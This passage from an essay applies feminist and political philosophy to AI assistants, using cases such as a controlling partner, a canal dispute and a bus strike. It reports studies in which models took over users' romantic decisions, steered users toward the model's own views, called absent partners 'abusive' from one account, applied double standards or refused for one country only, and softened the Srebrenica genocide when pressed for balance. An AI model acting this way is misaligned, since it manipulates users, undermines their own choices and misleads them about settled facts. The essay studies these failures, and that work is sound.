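Noddings originally held that people are less obliged to care for distant strangers when they have no hope of completing that care. Critics objected that this excuses comfortable people from thinking about global poverty and lets them favour their friends and relatives. She later accepted a stronger obligation to care about distant people, but still thought that no one could care for everyone directly. Held's division between law and family life answers part of the objection, but an assistant would still have to recognise when a family matter affects outsiders, as the nursing home's form does.

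Another early objection was that care ethicists turn women's subordination into a virtue. Women do most of the unpaid caring, which often reduces their income and influence, and praising their devotion may help keep things that way. Held agrees that an ethic of care must also address how a society divides the work. Tronto's term "privileged irresponsibility" describes people who can pay others to provide care and then take no responsibility for whether it is adequate. So an assistant that admired the woman's patience and suggested breathing exercises would fail by care ethicists' own standards. It should ask what her stepdaughter and the health service could do. If it recommends a night carer, it should also mention what a fair wage would be.

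### Can software care, and for whom?

Gabriel and colleagues doubt that people and assistants can care for each other. They write that an assistant has no authentic will or emotions, so a user's disappointment or anger can't affect it the way it would affect a friend. By Noddings' definition, such a system could only imitate care. Daniel Engster, another care ethicist, defines care as helping people to meet vital needs, keep their basic capabilities and avoid suffering. He doesn't require affection, so some of what an assistant does could count as care.

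Engster's definition leaves out something the woman may value. If a neighbour sits up with her until two in the morning, she can see from his lost sleep that she matters to him, and she can do the same for him one day. An assistant loses no sleep, which can help at first, because people who fear being a burden often tell no one. She might tell the assistant first and the neighbour later, but it becomes a problem if she never tells the neighbour.

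*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) warns that substituting chatbots for care moves care out of relationships and institutions and leaves a gap in accountability. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) describes how accountability can also hinder care, when concerns about legal consequences keep doctors who use AI tools from caring practices. Designers can at least avoid presenting software as a person. *Resisting Humanization* (2026) reports that Chayn, a nonprofit for survivors of gender-based violence, deliberately limits humanlike cues in two of its AI products.

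Attentive software can also make people dependent on the company that runs it. Gabriel and colleagues cite reports that users felt they had lost a best friend when the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, discontinued some features. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) examined 14,081 comments from a Replika forum over four years and found that software faults distressed users. They conclude that such systems should be more robust. That would spare users some distress, but it could also deepen their attachment. Following Tronto's checklist adds to the dependence, since an assistant that follows up next week has to remember the husband's habits, and the more it remembers, the harder it is for his wife to switch to a competitor.

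Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers never design assistants to create emotional dependence, and they suggest learning from therapists, who combine friendliness with distance. Most of the participants who discussed the matter with Liu and Ishfaq wanted a chatbot to withdraw gradually as they learned to cope. One thought it should stop responding when a user kept asking the same question. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has little reason to build either kind of chatbot, and the second could be cruel. The woman may ask about her nights again and again because dementia lasts for years and the nights don't improve. The assistant could ask whether her stepdaughter might take Fridays, and keep answering the woman if the stepdaughter can't.

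## Whose wishes should an assistant serve if autonomy depends on relationships?

An assistant that pays attention to relationships will sometimes notice that a request serves somebody else better than the user. Suppose a woman's partner keeps both their wages in an account that only he can use and gives her a weekly allowance. She spent some of it on a train ticket to visit her sister, and he has stopped the allowance. She asks an assistant to help her apologise to him.

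User sovereignty is the design rule that an assistant should take the user's stated wishes as final within safety limits. An assistant following this rule would write the apology. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written principles, includes a version of the rule in which the model should treat users as intelligent adults and, if a request carries risks they may have missed, "make those risks clear and then respect their choice". OpenAI similarly objects to models that decide what someone "really" wants.

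The rule is attractive because the assistant does not have to judge how people live. It can help one user enter a convent and another leave one without taking a position on convents. The rule also protects people from advisers who assume they know what is best for them, as doctors and husbands have often assumed about women.

Feminist philosophers object that other people's pressure shapes what we wish for. If a woman wants to apologise to her partner because she needs her allowance back, an assistant that defers to her also gives him what he wants. The assistant is still neutral in aim, since it doesn't intend to favour him, but its help makes it slightly easier for him to run the household his way.

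### When is a choice her own?

People are autonomous, in the usual philosophical sense, when they act on reasons and values that are their own. Early feminist critics distrusted this ideal because it seemed to celebrate a self-made man who needed nobody. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects essays that try to rescue the ideal. Relational autonomy is the view that social relationships form, sustain or damage people's capacity to govern their own lives. Its supporters disagree about what makes a choice one's own, and Stoljar's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, groups their answers into several types.

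On procedural accounts, whether a choice is autonomous depends on how the person arrived at it, not on what she chose. For Marilyn Friedman, a choice is autonomous if the person has reflected on the desire behind it and endorsed that desire as part of what she deeply cares about. Even a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her beliefs about marriage can meet this standard, though Friedman thinks coercion makes such reflection less reliable. John Christman also requires that the woman would not reject her desire to stay, or feel estranged from it, if she considered how she came to have it.

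An assistant following Friedman might ask the woman whether she thinks she did something wrong or just wants the argument to end. Under Christman's test, it might ask when she began to feel that she needed permission to see her sister. If she still wanted to apologise, the assistant would write the apology without arguing further. Paul Benson objects that people can absorb a norm so thoroughly that they would never feel estranged from it. A woman who grew up watching her mother ask for housekeeping money might pass both tests easily.

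Substantive accounts therefore put conditions on what a person values. Stoljar argued in 2000 that women do not act autonomously when they act on oppressive norms they have internalised, such as the belief that a woman's worth lies mainly in her beauty. If the user believes that a wife may not travel without permission, her wish to apologise would not be autonomous on this account, however long she had thought about it. The assistant could help her say sorry for worrying him, decline to write that she had no right to go, and offer reasons for thinking that she did. To do this, it would have to judge which norms are oppressive, and user sovereignty was supposed to avoid that kind of judgment.

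Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's circumstances instead of her beliefs, and requires that she have actual power over the important parts of her life. In a standard example, a wife happily defers to her husband in everything, and Oshana says she lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". By the same reasoning, a released prisoner who would rather be back in prison is autonomous. An assistant following Oshana would ask the woman whether she could have paid for the ticket if her partner had said no. It would offer to explain how to open an account in her own name and where to get independent advice. Declining to write the apology would make little sense, since that would not give her any money.

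Andrea Westlund argues that people are self-governing only if they are ready to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One takes criticism seriously and responds to it, though it doesn't persuade her, and the other won't engage with it at all. Only the first is self-governing on this view. The assistant might ask what the user would say if her sister asked why she was apologising. A reply such as "he says I'm bad with money" gives his reason, so the assistant could ask whether she agrees with it. But someone who has fully accepted an oppressive norm can often defend it confidently, and someone who is frightened may not want to justify herself to a chatbot. Westlund requires the disposition to answer, so the user's silence in one conversation wouldn't show that she lacks it.

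### Adapted wishes and bad options

An adaptive preference is a wish that has changed to fit poor or unjust options. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (Nussbaum, 2001) describes working women in India who stayed with violent husbands. One of them, Vasanti, thought the violence was painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues that governments should secure basic capabilities for everyone, such as bodily safety and the ability to hold property, whether or not people have learned to live without them.

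Serene Khader thinks theorists have been too quick to conclude that such women don't know their own minds. According to a review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines adaptive preferences as ones that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't support it, and that people might change if their conditions improved and they examined these preferences. Such preferences don't have to be irrational or unconscious.

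Khader also warns against "psychologizing the structural", which means treating a choice between bad options as if it revealed what someone wants most. She thinks it is also a mistake to overlook that people sometimes have to give up one part of their well-being to protect another. A woman may risk HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband because refusing could cost her his income and her physical safety. That doesn't show that she doesn't value her health or can't stand up for herself. The woman who wants to apologise may likewise have no doubt that her partner is wrong. She needs her allowance by Friday, and an apology is the quickest way to get it. An assistant that responded with a paragraph about self-worth would misunderstand her.

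*The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020) extends this warning to accounts such as Oshana's, which make fair social conditions part of autonomy itself. On these accounts, oppressed people by definition have less autonomy than their oppressors. Respect for autonomy is the usual reason for letting people make their own decisions, so oppressed people lose some protection against interference. If both partners used the same assistant, and it trusted users in proportion to their autonomy, it would question her requests more than his.

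The mistake causes practical problems. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, an essay for general readers, Khader discusses girls in poor countries who leave school to marry. Some policymakers have tried to raise the girls' educational aspirations even after the girls had said the problem was a lack of jobs. A girl may dream of a career and still judge correctly that marriage is her only way out of severe poverty.

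Mackenzie tries to answer Khader's objection by separating three dimensions of autonomy: the skills to make decisions, the opportunities to act on them, and the sense of having the authority to do so. A woman could then lack opportunities without lacking judgment. Khader replies that this doesn't prevent paternalism unless Mackenzie also explains why people's own decisions should outweigh new opportunities they don't want.

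The reviewer of Khader's book objects that even if it is harmful to tell women that their preferences aren't autonomous, it doesn't follow that the preferences are autonomous. Khader answers in the 2020 paper that autonomy is partly a theorists' term, so philosophers may choose between reasonable definitions by asking what each would lead people to do. This will not satisfy someone who thinks there is a fact of the matter about whether Vasanti governs her own life. But an assistant can recognise that the woman has no access to her wages, and help with that, without deciding whether her wish to apologise is truly her own.

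### Theory and data about AI

Several recent works apply these ideas to AI but do not test them. Neuman observes that people's preferences may have adapted to oppressive conditions and concludes that developers should treat them as evidence, not as the final standard. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their conversations with AI. A developer who checks only whether users got what they asked for therefore can't tell an assistant that respects them from one that has shaped what they want. For the same reason, her partner's contentment with an apologetic girlfriend would be poor evidence.

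In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) start from the idea that people continually become who they are through their relationships. They worry that assistants will predict, and so intercept, what people were about to do. For example, an assistant that remembered a user's three earlier apologies might draft a fourth before she had decided to make one. An assistant might also keep feeding her existing preferences until she found it hard to notice that she wanted something else, or exploit her changeable desires to keep her engaged. The paper offers this framework as a way to ask questions and reports no data.

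In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over decisions that should express their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand but were more common when people discussed relationships. In some conversations, Claude supplied complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some users later regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

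In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received higher approval than average. A developer who trains a model on such ratings could therefore reward it for taking over. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone.

Their definition of disempowerment is close to Friedman's and Christman's accounts. They hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within a situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By this measure, a conversation in which the woman understood her position and chose to apologise would raise no concern, even though she still couldn't buy a train ticket. Oshana would say this measure leaves out what matters most.

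An assistant can also fail by pushing its own opinion. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models pick a side on 220 questions without a correct answer, including moral dilemmas and questions about everyday social conventions. When then asked to argue for one side, every model did so with almost no trace of its own choice. But when a user described a hypothetical decision, mentioned a leaning and asked for help thinking it through, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies if they had picked the other side, compared with 16% if they had picked the same one. The models steered users most on moral questions.

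The study did not examine controlling relationships, so its results apply to the woman only by analogy. If the pattern holds, the model would write her a fluent apology when she asked for one and give its opinion of her relationship when she asked whether to send it.

### One side of one conversation

The assistant knows only what the woman has typed. She may have a gambling problem and have asked her partner to hold the money, in which case the train ticket broke an agreement she had proposed. Or the couple may belong to a church in which husbands manage the household's money and wives can see the accounts. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude declared people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing about them from one user. Such a verdict may be correct, but the assistant can seldom know whether it is.

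Religious lives are especially easy to misjudge. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* argues that Oshana's and Westlund's accounts of autonomy can't explain the agency of women in Egypt's mosque movement, because both accounts are based on self-government, while the women's ideal is to perfect their moral capacity. An assistant that looked for signs of self-government could mistake a demanding religious discipline for submission. Khader calls this kind of mistake "confusing difference with deprivation".

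Misplaced concern can also do harm. Benson describes a doctor who treats his passionate, excitable wife as mentally unstable. Because she trusts his expertise, she comes to doubt her own competence. Benson thinks she loses autonomy as a result, though she can still reason well. An assistant that kept suggesting to the woman that her wishes weren't really hers might have a similar effect, and she may already hear something like it at home.

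Research on disability offers a better question to ask her. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers about the social side of assistive technology and found that researchers tended to equate autonomy with doing things alone. They propose aiming instead for relational sovereignty, a disabled person's authority to decide when to rely on others and on what terms. Their evidence comes from published studies that the first author selected for conceptual richness, and their proposal is a framework for designers rather than a tested design.

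The distinction applies beyond disability. A blind woman whose husband reads out the bank statements and pays the bills depends on him, but she may have chosen the arrangement and be able to end it tomorrow. So the assistant could ask the woman with the train ticket whether she and her partner agreed that he would hold the money, and whether she could change that. The gambler and the churchgoer could answer such questions without defending their way of life. The difficulty Benson raised remains, because a woman who had never imagined another arrangement might say she had agreed to this one.

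Defenders of user sovereignty can reply that an assistant may widen a person's options without overriding her request. It would write the apology and add a sentence about how she could get access to her own wages. Khader mainly criticizes paternalism that makes a chosen course of action burdensome, and one extra sentence adds little burden for the woman. A liberal can accept the added sentence too, since letting people control what they earn is a principle of right and doesn't require any particular view of marriage.

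Oshana would rightly say that a sentence of information leaves the woman as poor as before. The assistant also decides which options to mention, so it could steer her while appearing only to inform her, much as the models in Pradhan and colleagues' experiment did. If her partner reads her phone, a saved conversation about opening a secret account could put her in danger, so the assistant should ask whether it is safe to discuss this there before going into detail. If she says she only wants the apology, it should write the apology and not bring up the account every time she returns.

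Her request also leaves more open than user sovereignty suggests, because she hasn't said what she is apologising for. The assistant could write "I'm sorry I didn't tell you about the ticket" or "I'm sorry, I'll always ask before I see my sister". Both do what she asked, but the second makes a promise she never mentioned, and he could hold her to it. The assistant should start with the first and let her change it. She knows better than the assistant what he will accept, and she may decide to add the promise to get her allowance back.

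## Does balance between unequal parties favour the stronger one?

The woman whose partner stopped her allowance might ask the assistant who is right instead of asking for an apology. A balanced reply would explain that she wants freedom and he wants security, and suggest that they meet halfway. But he already controls all the money, and nothing changes until they agree where halfway is, so he can hold out longer than she can.

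Liberal neutrality doesn't require this kind of balance, because it concerns conceptions of the good. Whether a woman may spend her own wages is a question of right, so a liberal can take her side. But developers also want assistants to be balanced on contested political questions, and many of those are disputes between a stronger party and a weaker one.

### MacKinnon on neutral rules

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989) that a neutral standard preserves whatever inequality it starts from. Men have power over women in families and workplaces before any court gets involved. A liberal state treats this as the starting point and counts only departures from it as interference. It then gives everyone the same freedoms, which are worth most to people who already have power. For example, a husband and wife both have a right to privacy at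 home, but if he hits her, that right mostly protects him.

MacKinnon thinks conscientious officials make this worse. According to the abstract of her earlier article *Feminism, Marxism, Method and the State*, the government enforces male norms most closely when it sticks most closely to precedent, facts and what legislators intended, and this is also when it is hardest to notice that these norms express a point of view. Rape law is one of her main examples. A court may ask whether the man reasonably believed the woman consented. If men commonly take silence for consent, his belief will look reasonable, and a scrupulous judge may acquit him whatever she experienced.

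This can also happen outside sex equality. In 1959, the law professor Herbert Wechsler said he welcomed the end of segregated schools but could not find a neutral principle that justified the Supreme Court's decision against them. He saw a conflict between black families who wanted to associate with white families and white families who did not want to associate with them, and he couldn't say why one wish should prevail. This description makes the two sides look symmetrical only because it leaves out who had set up segregation and why.

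MacKinnon's argument goes too far if it means that sticking to the facts always helps the powerful. Women who campaigned for equal pay needed accurate figures on what employers paid men. An assistant can report that women do most of the housework without implying that they should.

### The view from nowhere

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a related argument in a chapter of *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), also available in Portuguese as *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico* (Young, 2012). She argued that nobody can be fully impartial, because people understand moral questions, and care about them, through their own histories and attachments. Those who try to be impartial end up presenting their own assumptions as objective facts about human nature. Where some groups dominate others, the assumptions that pass for neutral are usually those of the dominant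 groups, and everyone else seems to be pleading for a special interest. This can happen even if nobody is being selfish.

Suppose a warehouse worker asks whether a strike for higher pay would be justified. The assistant lists late deliveries and lost revenue as harms of striking, but doesn't list another year of low wages as a harm of not striking, because low wages are how things already are. The manager would probably find this answer fair.

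Okin suggested that people could be impartial by imagining themselves in every position in turn, much as Neuman hopes a language model might approximate a view from everywhere. Young replies that people can't fully adopt the viewpoint of someone whose social position is very different from theirs. But an assistant doesn't need complete empathy to notice the missing wages. Young herself says that moral reasoning requires people to step back from their immediate interests and consider other people's claims, which is close to what many liberals mean by impartiality.

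Young also objects that belief in impartial decision-makers helps to justify hierarchy, an objection that would apply even to a very fair assistant. If a manager or an official has already considered everyone's interests, letting the people affected decide anything seems unnecessary. Young wants the affected groups to have a voice and a vote instead, so that they have to listen to one another.

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere "the god trick". One of her examples is a National Geographic anniversary book with pictures of the outer planets. People assembled the pictures from digital signals and enhanced the colours, though they seem to show just what is there. They aren't fakes, but a reader who knows about the colours can use them better. Haraway concludes that a view is more objective when it is clear where it comes from, because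 others can then hold the viewer to account.

She is just as critical of relativism, which she calls "being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". The phrase fits an assistant that lists four views without indicating how it chose them. But saying where a view comes from doesn't correct it. Putting a mining company's name on its report about river pollution doesn't make the report more accurate, though readers will know which figures to check.

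### Splitting the difference

In a hypothetical dispute, two villages share an irrigation canal. The upstream village controls the gate and takes 80% of the water. It now wants 90%, while the downstream village wants equal shares. A mediator who chose the midpoint would give 70% to the upstream village and 30% to the downstream one.

The downstream village gains ten points, so this compromise does not preserve the status quo. But the upstream village still gets more than twice as much as its neighbour, which is too much if equal shares would be fair. It also gained by asking for more than it had, since the midpoint would have been 65% if it had only asked to keep its 80%. And if the downstream farmers had been too frightened to ask for more than 25%, the midpoint would have given the upstream village 82.5%, which is more than it had before.

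Splitting the difference therefore rewards whoever asks for more, and powerful people can usually do that with little risk. But it doesn't always favour them unfairly. If the upstream village farms four times as much land, 80% of the water might be a fair share, and the compromise would give it less just because its neighbour asked for half. The midpoint depends only on what each side demands, and either demand may be unreasonable.

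An assistant that only reports both demands has not recommended 70%, and a reader could still conclude that the downstream village is completely right. The arithmetic is therefore no objection to balanced information as such. But if the assistant mentions the 90% and the 50% and leaves out the present 80% and the gate, readers can't tell that one village wants more of what it already has. The assistant can solve this by including those two facts.

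The effect MacKinnon describes is harder to avoid. If the report leaves everyone undecided, the upstream village keeps taking 80%. But that alone does not make the report biased, because people who don't know enough about the canal ought to be undecided.

### Advice about controlling partners

Relationship advice offers a way to test how assistants treat unequal parties. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested four inexpensive models (GPT-4.1-nano, Ministral 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and DeepSeek v3.2) on 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice. Each model answered every post, and van Nuenen compared its answers with the human comments that had the most votes.

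The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did, but they were less likely to recommend leaving. Van Nuenen counted expressions about leaving, such as "divorce" and "walk away", as a share of all expressions about leaving or staying. On 153 posts, many about controlling behaviour or infidelity, at least 70% of the human comments leaned towards leaving. On these posts, expressions about leaving made up 87% of the total in the top comments and 34% to 57% in the models' answers, which averaged about half the human figure.

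Across all the posts, commenters used about five phrases that gave permission to act, such as "you can leave", for every phrase that affirmed the person's feelings or worth, such as "you deserve better". The models used about four affirming phrases for every one that gave permission.

In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling and told her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. That might be good advice for two people with an equal say in their marriage, but this woman would have to negotiate with a man who might punish her for it. The models were also much more likely than the commenters to suggest considering the partner's perspective, and Ministral 8B did so 32 times as often.

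Van Nuenen uses the forum only as a point of comparison and does not treat its advice as correct. Its users vote for blunt, confident comments, often assume that people can afford to leave, and have heard only one side. Leaving a violent partner can also be dangerous, so telling a woman to run may put her at greater risk than helping her plan.

Van Nuenen argues that the models hold back however clear the situation is, because the gap between models and commenters was widest on the 153 posts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those posts were selected on the basis that commenters favoured leaving, so the commenters' figure was bound to be high. The models' figures also rose, from 20–40% across all posts to 34–57% on these, which is proportionally about as much as the commenters' rise from 58% to 87%.

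Another result supports the argument better. Even on the 891 posts where all four models agreed that the problem was some kind of harm, only 39% of the relevant expressions in their advice were about leaving, compared with 64% in the top comments. More advanced models may behave differently, and some may make the opposite mistake, as Claude did when it called absent partners "toxic" or "abusive" based on one person's account.

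### Balance in wartime

*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, each in 90 three-turn conversations about armed conflicts. A response failed if, for example, it presented genocide denial as a legitimate opinion or missed an ethnic slur badly enough to mislead people. Failure rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4.

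In 15 of each configuration's conversations, the user pressed for balance or neutrality, and five of the nine configurations failed at least 80% of the time. In one conversation, the user was editing a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, which two international courts have ruled was genocide. Some Serbian partners had suggested that the word "genocide" might prejudice readers. Grok 4 changed the title to refer to "The Srebrenica Events" and moved "genocide" to a later section, where it appeared as one interpretation among several.

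This is mainly a failure of accuracy. Anthropic's rule of reticence, for example, does not apply to settled facts, so Claude could follow it and still call Srebrenica a genocide. The results therefore show that people can use a request for balance to get a model to soften an established finding, not that balance is wrong when a question is open. The models may also simply have been sycophantic, as Kryshtal suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the conversations and was also one of the models tested, so its good results need an independent check.

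The average scores were worst for conversations about Israel and Palestine and about Russia and Ukraine. People on opposite sides often disagree about which facts are settled and which should come first. A supporter of Israel might start with the massacre of 7 October 2023, and a supporter of the Palestinians with decades of occupation. Each could see the other's starting point as a way of excusing something. A score for false balance therefore depends partly on which claims the people who wrote the scoring rules treated as settled.

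In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite fault, which is applying different standards to the same act. They described violations of international law in pairs of scenarios that differed only in which country was the aggressor and which was the target. Seven models with downloadable weights answered a total of 5,600 pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored, from 0 to 15, how differently a model had treated the two countries.

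All seven models were 0.5 to 2.1 points less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than about invented countries or pairs such as France and Germany. Some models refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. These scores measure unevenness and do not show whether the stronger country benefited. But a small country has a lot to gain from a model that is willing to describe an invasion as one, regardless of which country is responsible.

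Applying the same standard to both armies can lead to unequal blame, and it leaves room for sympathy with people on both sides. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2025), a study of war reporting, recommends "humanizing all sides in conflict". An assistant could follow that advice by describing the fear of conscripts in both armies and still say which army crossed the border.

### Should an assistant favour the weaker party?

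Young argues that equality sometimes requires different treatment for disadvantaged groups, such as special rights for pregnant workers. A developer might infer that an assistant should give extra weight to the weaker party, but someone would then have to decide who that is. Palestinians face a much stronger army, while many Israelis point to Iran and its allies. American conservatives often feel outnumbered in universities and newsrooms, and progressives point to the money behind conservative campaigns. Even at the canal, the downstream village might have a friend in the ministry who can send the police. A company that settled such questions in private would be deciding for the parties from above, which is what Young objects to.

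The weaker party may also be wrong. Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) sets out the idea behind standpoint theory, that oppressed people may know some things better than privileged people do because of their experience. The downstream farmers know which days the water stops. Love of All Wisdom's *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026), a philosophy blog post, replies that oppression can also make people's views less accurate, for example by depriving them of a scientific education. The farmers may blame theft when the canal has a leak. Wylie limits her claim to some kinds of knowledge, and Haraway warns against romanticising the point of view of the oppressed. An assistant should make an effort to find out what the farmers have seen, then check their account as it would anyone else's.

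Weak parties also need equal rules. Young grants in *Social Movements and the Politics of Difference* (1990), another chapter of her book, that the ideal of removing group differences has been "enormously important in the history of emancipatory politics". MacKinnon, for example, argued that sexual harassment was sex discrimination, and she was co-counsel for Mechelle Vinson, a bank employee whose case helped persuade the Supreme Court to agree in 1986. The law already banned discrimination against either sex, though MacKinnon could fairly answer that it did little for harassed women until people like her changed what judges counted as discrimination. Once they had, the equal rule gave Vinson a claim that the bank couldn't dismiss as a plea for special favours.

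An assistant usually hears only one party's account. If it favoured whoever seemed weaker, people would learn to describe themselves as weaker. A controlling husband could write that his wife frightens him, though some husbands who wrote this would be telling the truth.

None of these replies prevents an assistant from describing who has power over whom. It could judge both villages' demands by the same criteria, such as how much land each farms and what they agreed in the past. It could also say that the upstream village holds the gate and will keep its 80% if the talks fail. Before it suggests a conversation to the woman whose husband times her shopping, it could ask what happens when she disagrees with him. If she says he takes her phone away, the assistant should not recommend the conversation and should help her find someone who can plan with her safely.

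## Do civil, balanced answers take the politics out of political conflict?

An assistant could describe the two villages' dispute fairly, including who controls the gate, and then suggest that the villagers listen to one another. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe would object to that suggestion, because the villagers may understand each other well and still want the same water. She thinks liberals tend to treat such conflicts as failures of reasoning. In her view, people in a democracy need to fight out these conflicts openly, under rules that stop opponents from becoming enemies.

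### With Schmitt and against him

Mouffe developed her theory partly by arguing with Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who despised liberalism and joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt held that politics always divides people into friends and enemies. He also thought that liberal democracy contradicts itself, because liberals regard all human beings as equals while a democracy gives equal political rights only to its own people. In *Carl Schmitt and the Paradox of Democracy*, Mouffe (1997) agrees that every democracy has to decide who belongs to its people, but she denies that the contradiction makes liberal democracy unworkable. A care worker who has no vote because she was born abroad can appeal to human rights to challenge her exclusion, but she needs a particular country's parliament to turn her appeal into law.

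*For an Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 2020), a reprint of the introduction to her 1993 book *The Return of the Political*, describes Mouffe's approach as thinking "with Schmitt, against Schmitt". She keeps his claim that politics needs an "us" and a "them", but distinguishes antagonism, in which enemies want to destroy each other, from agonism, in which adversaries fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, as socialists and free-market liberals do. *Chantal Mouffe vs. Carl Schmitt* (Smoleński, 2012) points out that this is much tamer than Schmitt's idea of politics, which involves a real possibility of death.

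Mouffe's other main idea is hegemony, which she developed with Ernesto Laclau in the 1980s. A hegemony is a social order that people set up by excluding alternatives and that now looks natural. In 1800, for example, British workers who banded together to demand higher wages were committing a crime. Parliament repealed that law in 1824. British workers can now lawfully strike after a ballot, but not in support of workers at an unrelated company. Many people take these rules for granted, though each came out of a political fight that somebody lost. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe concludes that the ground on which political opponents meet "is never neutral".

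### Can reason hide an exclusion?

Mouffe's main targets are Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion among equals. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) argues that both men try to mark out an area where people can agree without excluding anyone. Rawls does this by keeping religious and philosophical doctrines out of the justification for basic political principles. Habermas separates questions of justice, which he thinks reason can settle for everyone, from questions about how to live. But people disagree about where the boundaries of this area should be, so drawing them is a political choice. Mouffe accepts that a democracy needs limits, but she objects when people present those limits as requirements of reason and so avoid responsibility for them.

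She also doubts that any procedure is neutral. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, she argues that people can follow a rule together only if they already agree, in practice, about how to apply it. For example, a public meeting might require everyone to speak calmly and stick to the point. A planning lawyer will find this easy, but a tenant about to lose her home may seem out of order if she raises her voice.

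Rawls can reply that he never hid the moral content of his idea of the reasonable. Habermas's supporters have a stronger reply. If every order excludes someone and none has better reasons behind it than the others, it's unclear why anyone should object to a particular exclusion. A woman who couldn't vote in 1900 thought her exclusion was unjustified, not just that her side had lost. Mouffe can say her exclusion violated equality, but then she has to argue that this interpretation of equality is better than her opponents', which is the kind of argument Habermas wanted people to have.

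Mouffe also predicts that if the main parties offer voters no real choice, people will identify with other groups, such as a nation or a religion, and come to see their opponents as evil. A review of her 2005 book *On the Political* quotes her describing this as politics "played out in the moral register". Austria fits the prediction well. Its two largest parties began governing together in 1987 and were still doing so in 1999, when the far-right Freedom Party won 27% of the vote. The United States fits it badly, because Republicans and Democrats moved further apart while their supporters came to dislike each other more. Mouffe could reply that Americans were fighting over morals and identities rather than real political alternatives, but the parties' positions on guns, taxes and healthcare are political alternatives by most standards.

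### How a strike becomes a misunderstanding

Suppose a British bus company plans to stop paying its 400 drivers for their half-hour breaks. At £16 an hour and 220 shifts a year, each driver would lose £1,760, and the company would save £704,000. A driver asks an assistant whether she should vote to strike. The table breaks an imagined answer into steps.

| Line in the answer | What changes |
|---|---|
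| Both sides have valid concerns. | Two claims to the same £704,000 become two concerns, which can both be valid. |
| Drivers may feel undervalued, while managers face cost pressures. | The drivers' loss becomes a feeling, and the company's decision becomes something that happened to it. |
| Disputes like this often start with poor communication. | The conflict of interests becomes a misunderstanding. |
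| Open dialogue can help everyone move forward. | The remedy fits the misunderstanding, and the strike vote she asked about drops out. |
| Paying for half of each break could work for everyone. | A loss of £880 per driver becomes common ground. |

Every line sounds reasonable, and some may be true. Together, the lines depoliticize the dispute by treating a conflict over money and power as a problem of communication. Mouffe accepts compromises, but as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". If the company agreed to pay for half of each break, the drivers could still vote to strike for the other half next year.

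The third line has some merit. The economist John Hicks pointed out in 1932 that a strike costs both sides money, so they would do better to agree at the start on whatever they will eventually settle for. One common explanation for why they don't is that each side lacks information. The drivers may not believe that the company is short of money, in which case opening its accounts could prevent a strike. But the accounts would only show how much money there is to divide, and the drivers and the owners would still both want it.

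Liberal theory doesn't require the imagined answer, which reads more like institutional caution than like Rawls or Habermas. Rawls hoped for agreement on basic principles and expected people to go on disagreeing about much else. Habermas, as Mouffe herself reports, accepted that interest groups can settle disputes over distribution only by compromise.

An answer about immigration can leave out the politics in a similar way. An assistant might list economic benefits and pressure on housing, then recommend a balanced approach that combines secure borders with compassion. Evidence can settle some questions here, such as how immigration affects rents. But people also disagree about whether a country may put its own citizens' interests first. This is the tension Mouffe found in Schmitt between the equality of all human beings and the equality of citizens. The assistant resolves this tension without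 mentioning it when it recommends a "balanced approach", and it makes people who want open borders, or almost no immigration, look unbalanced.

### Losing the habit of politics

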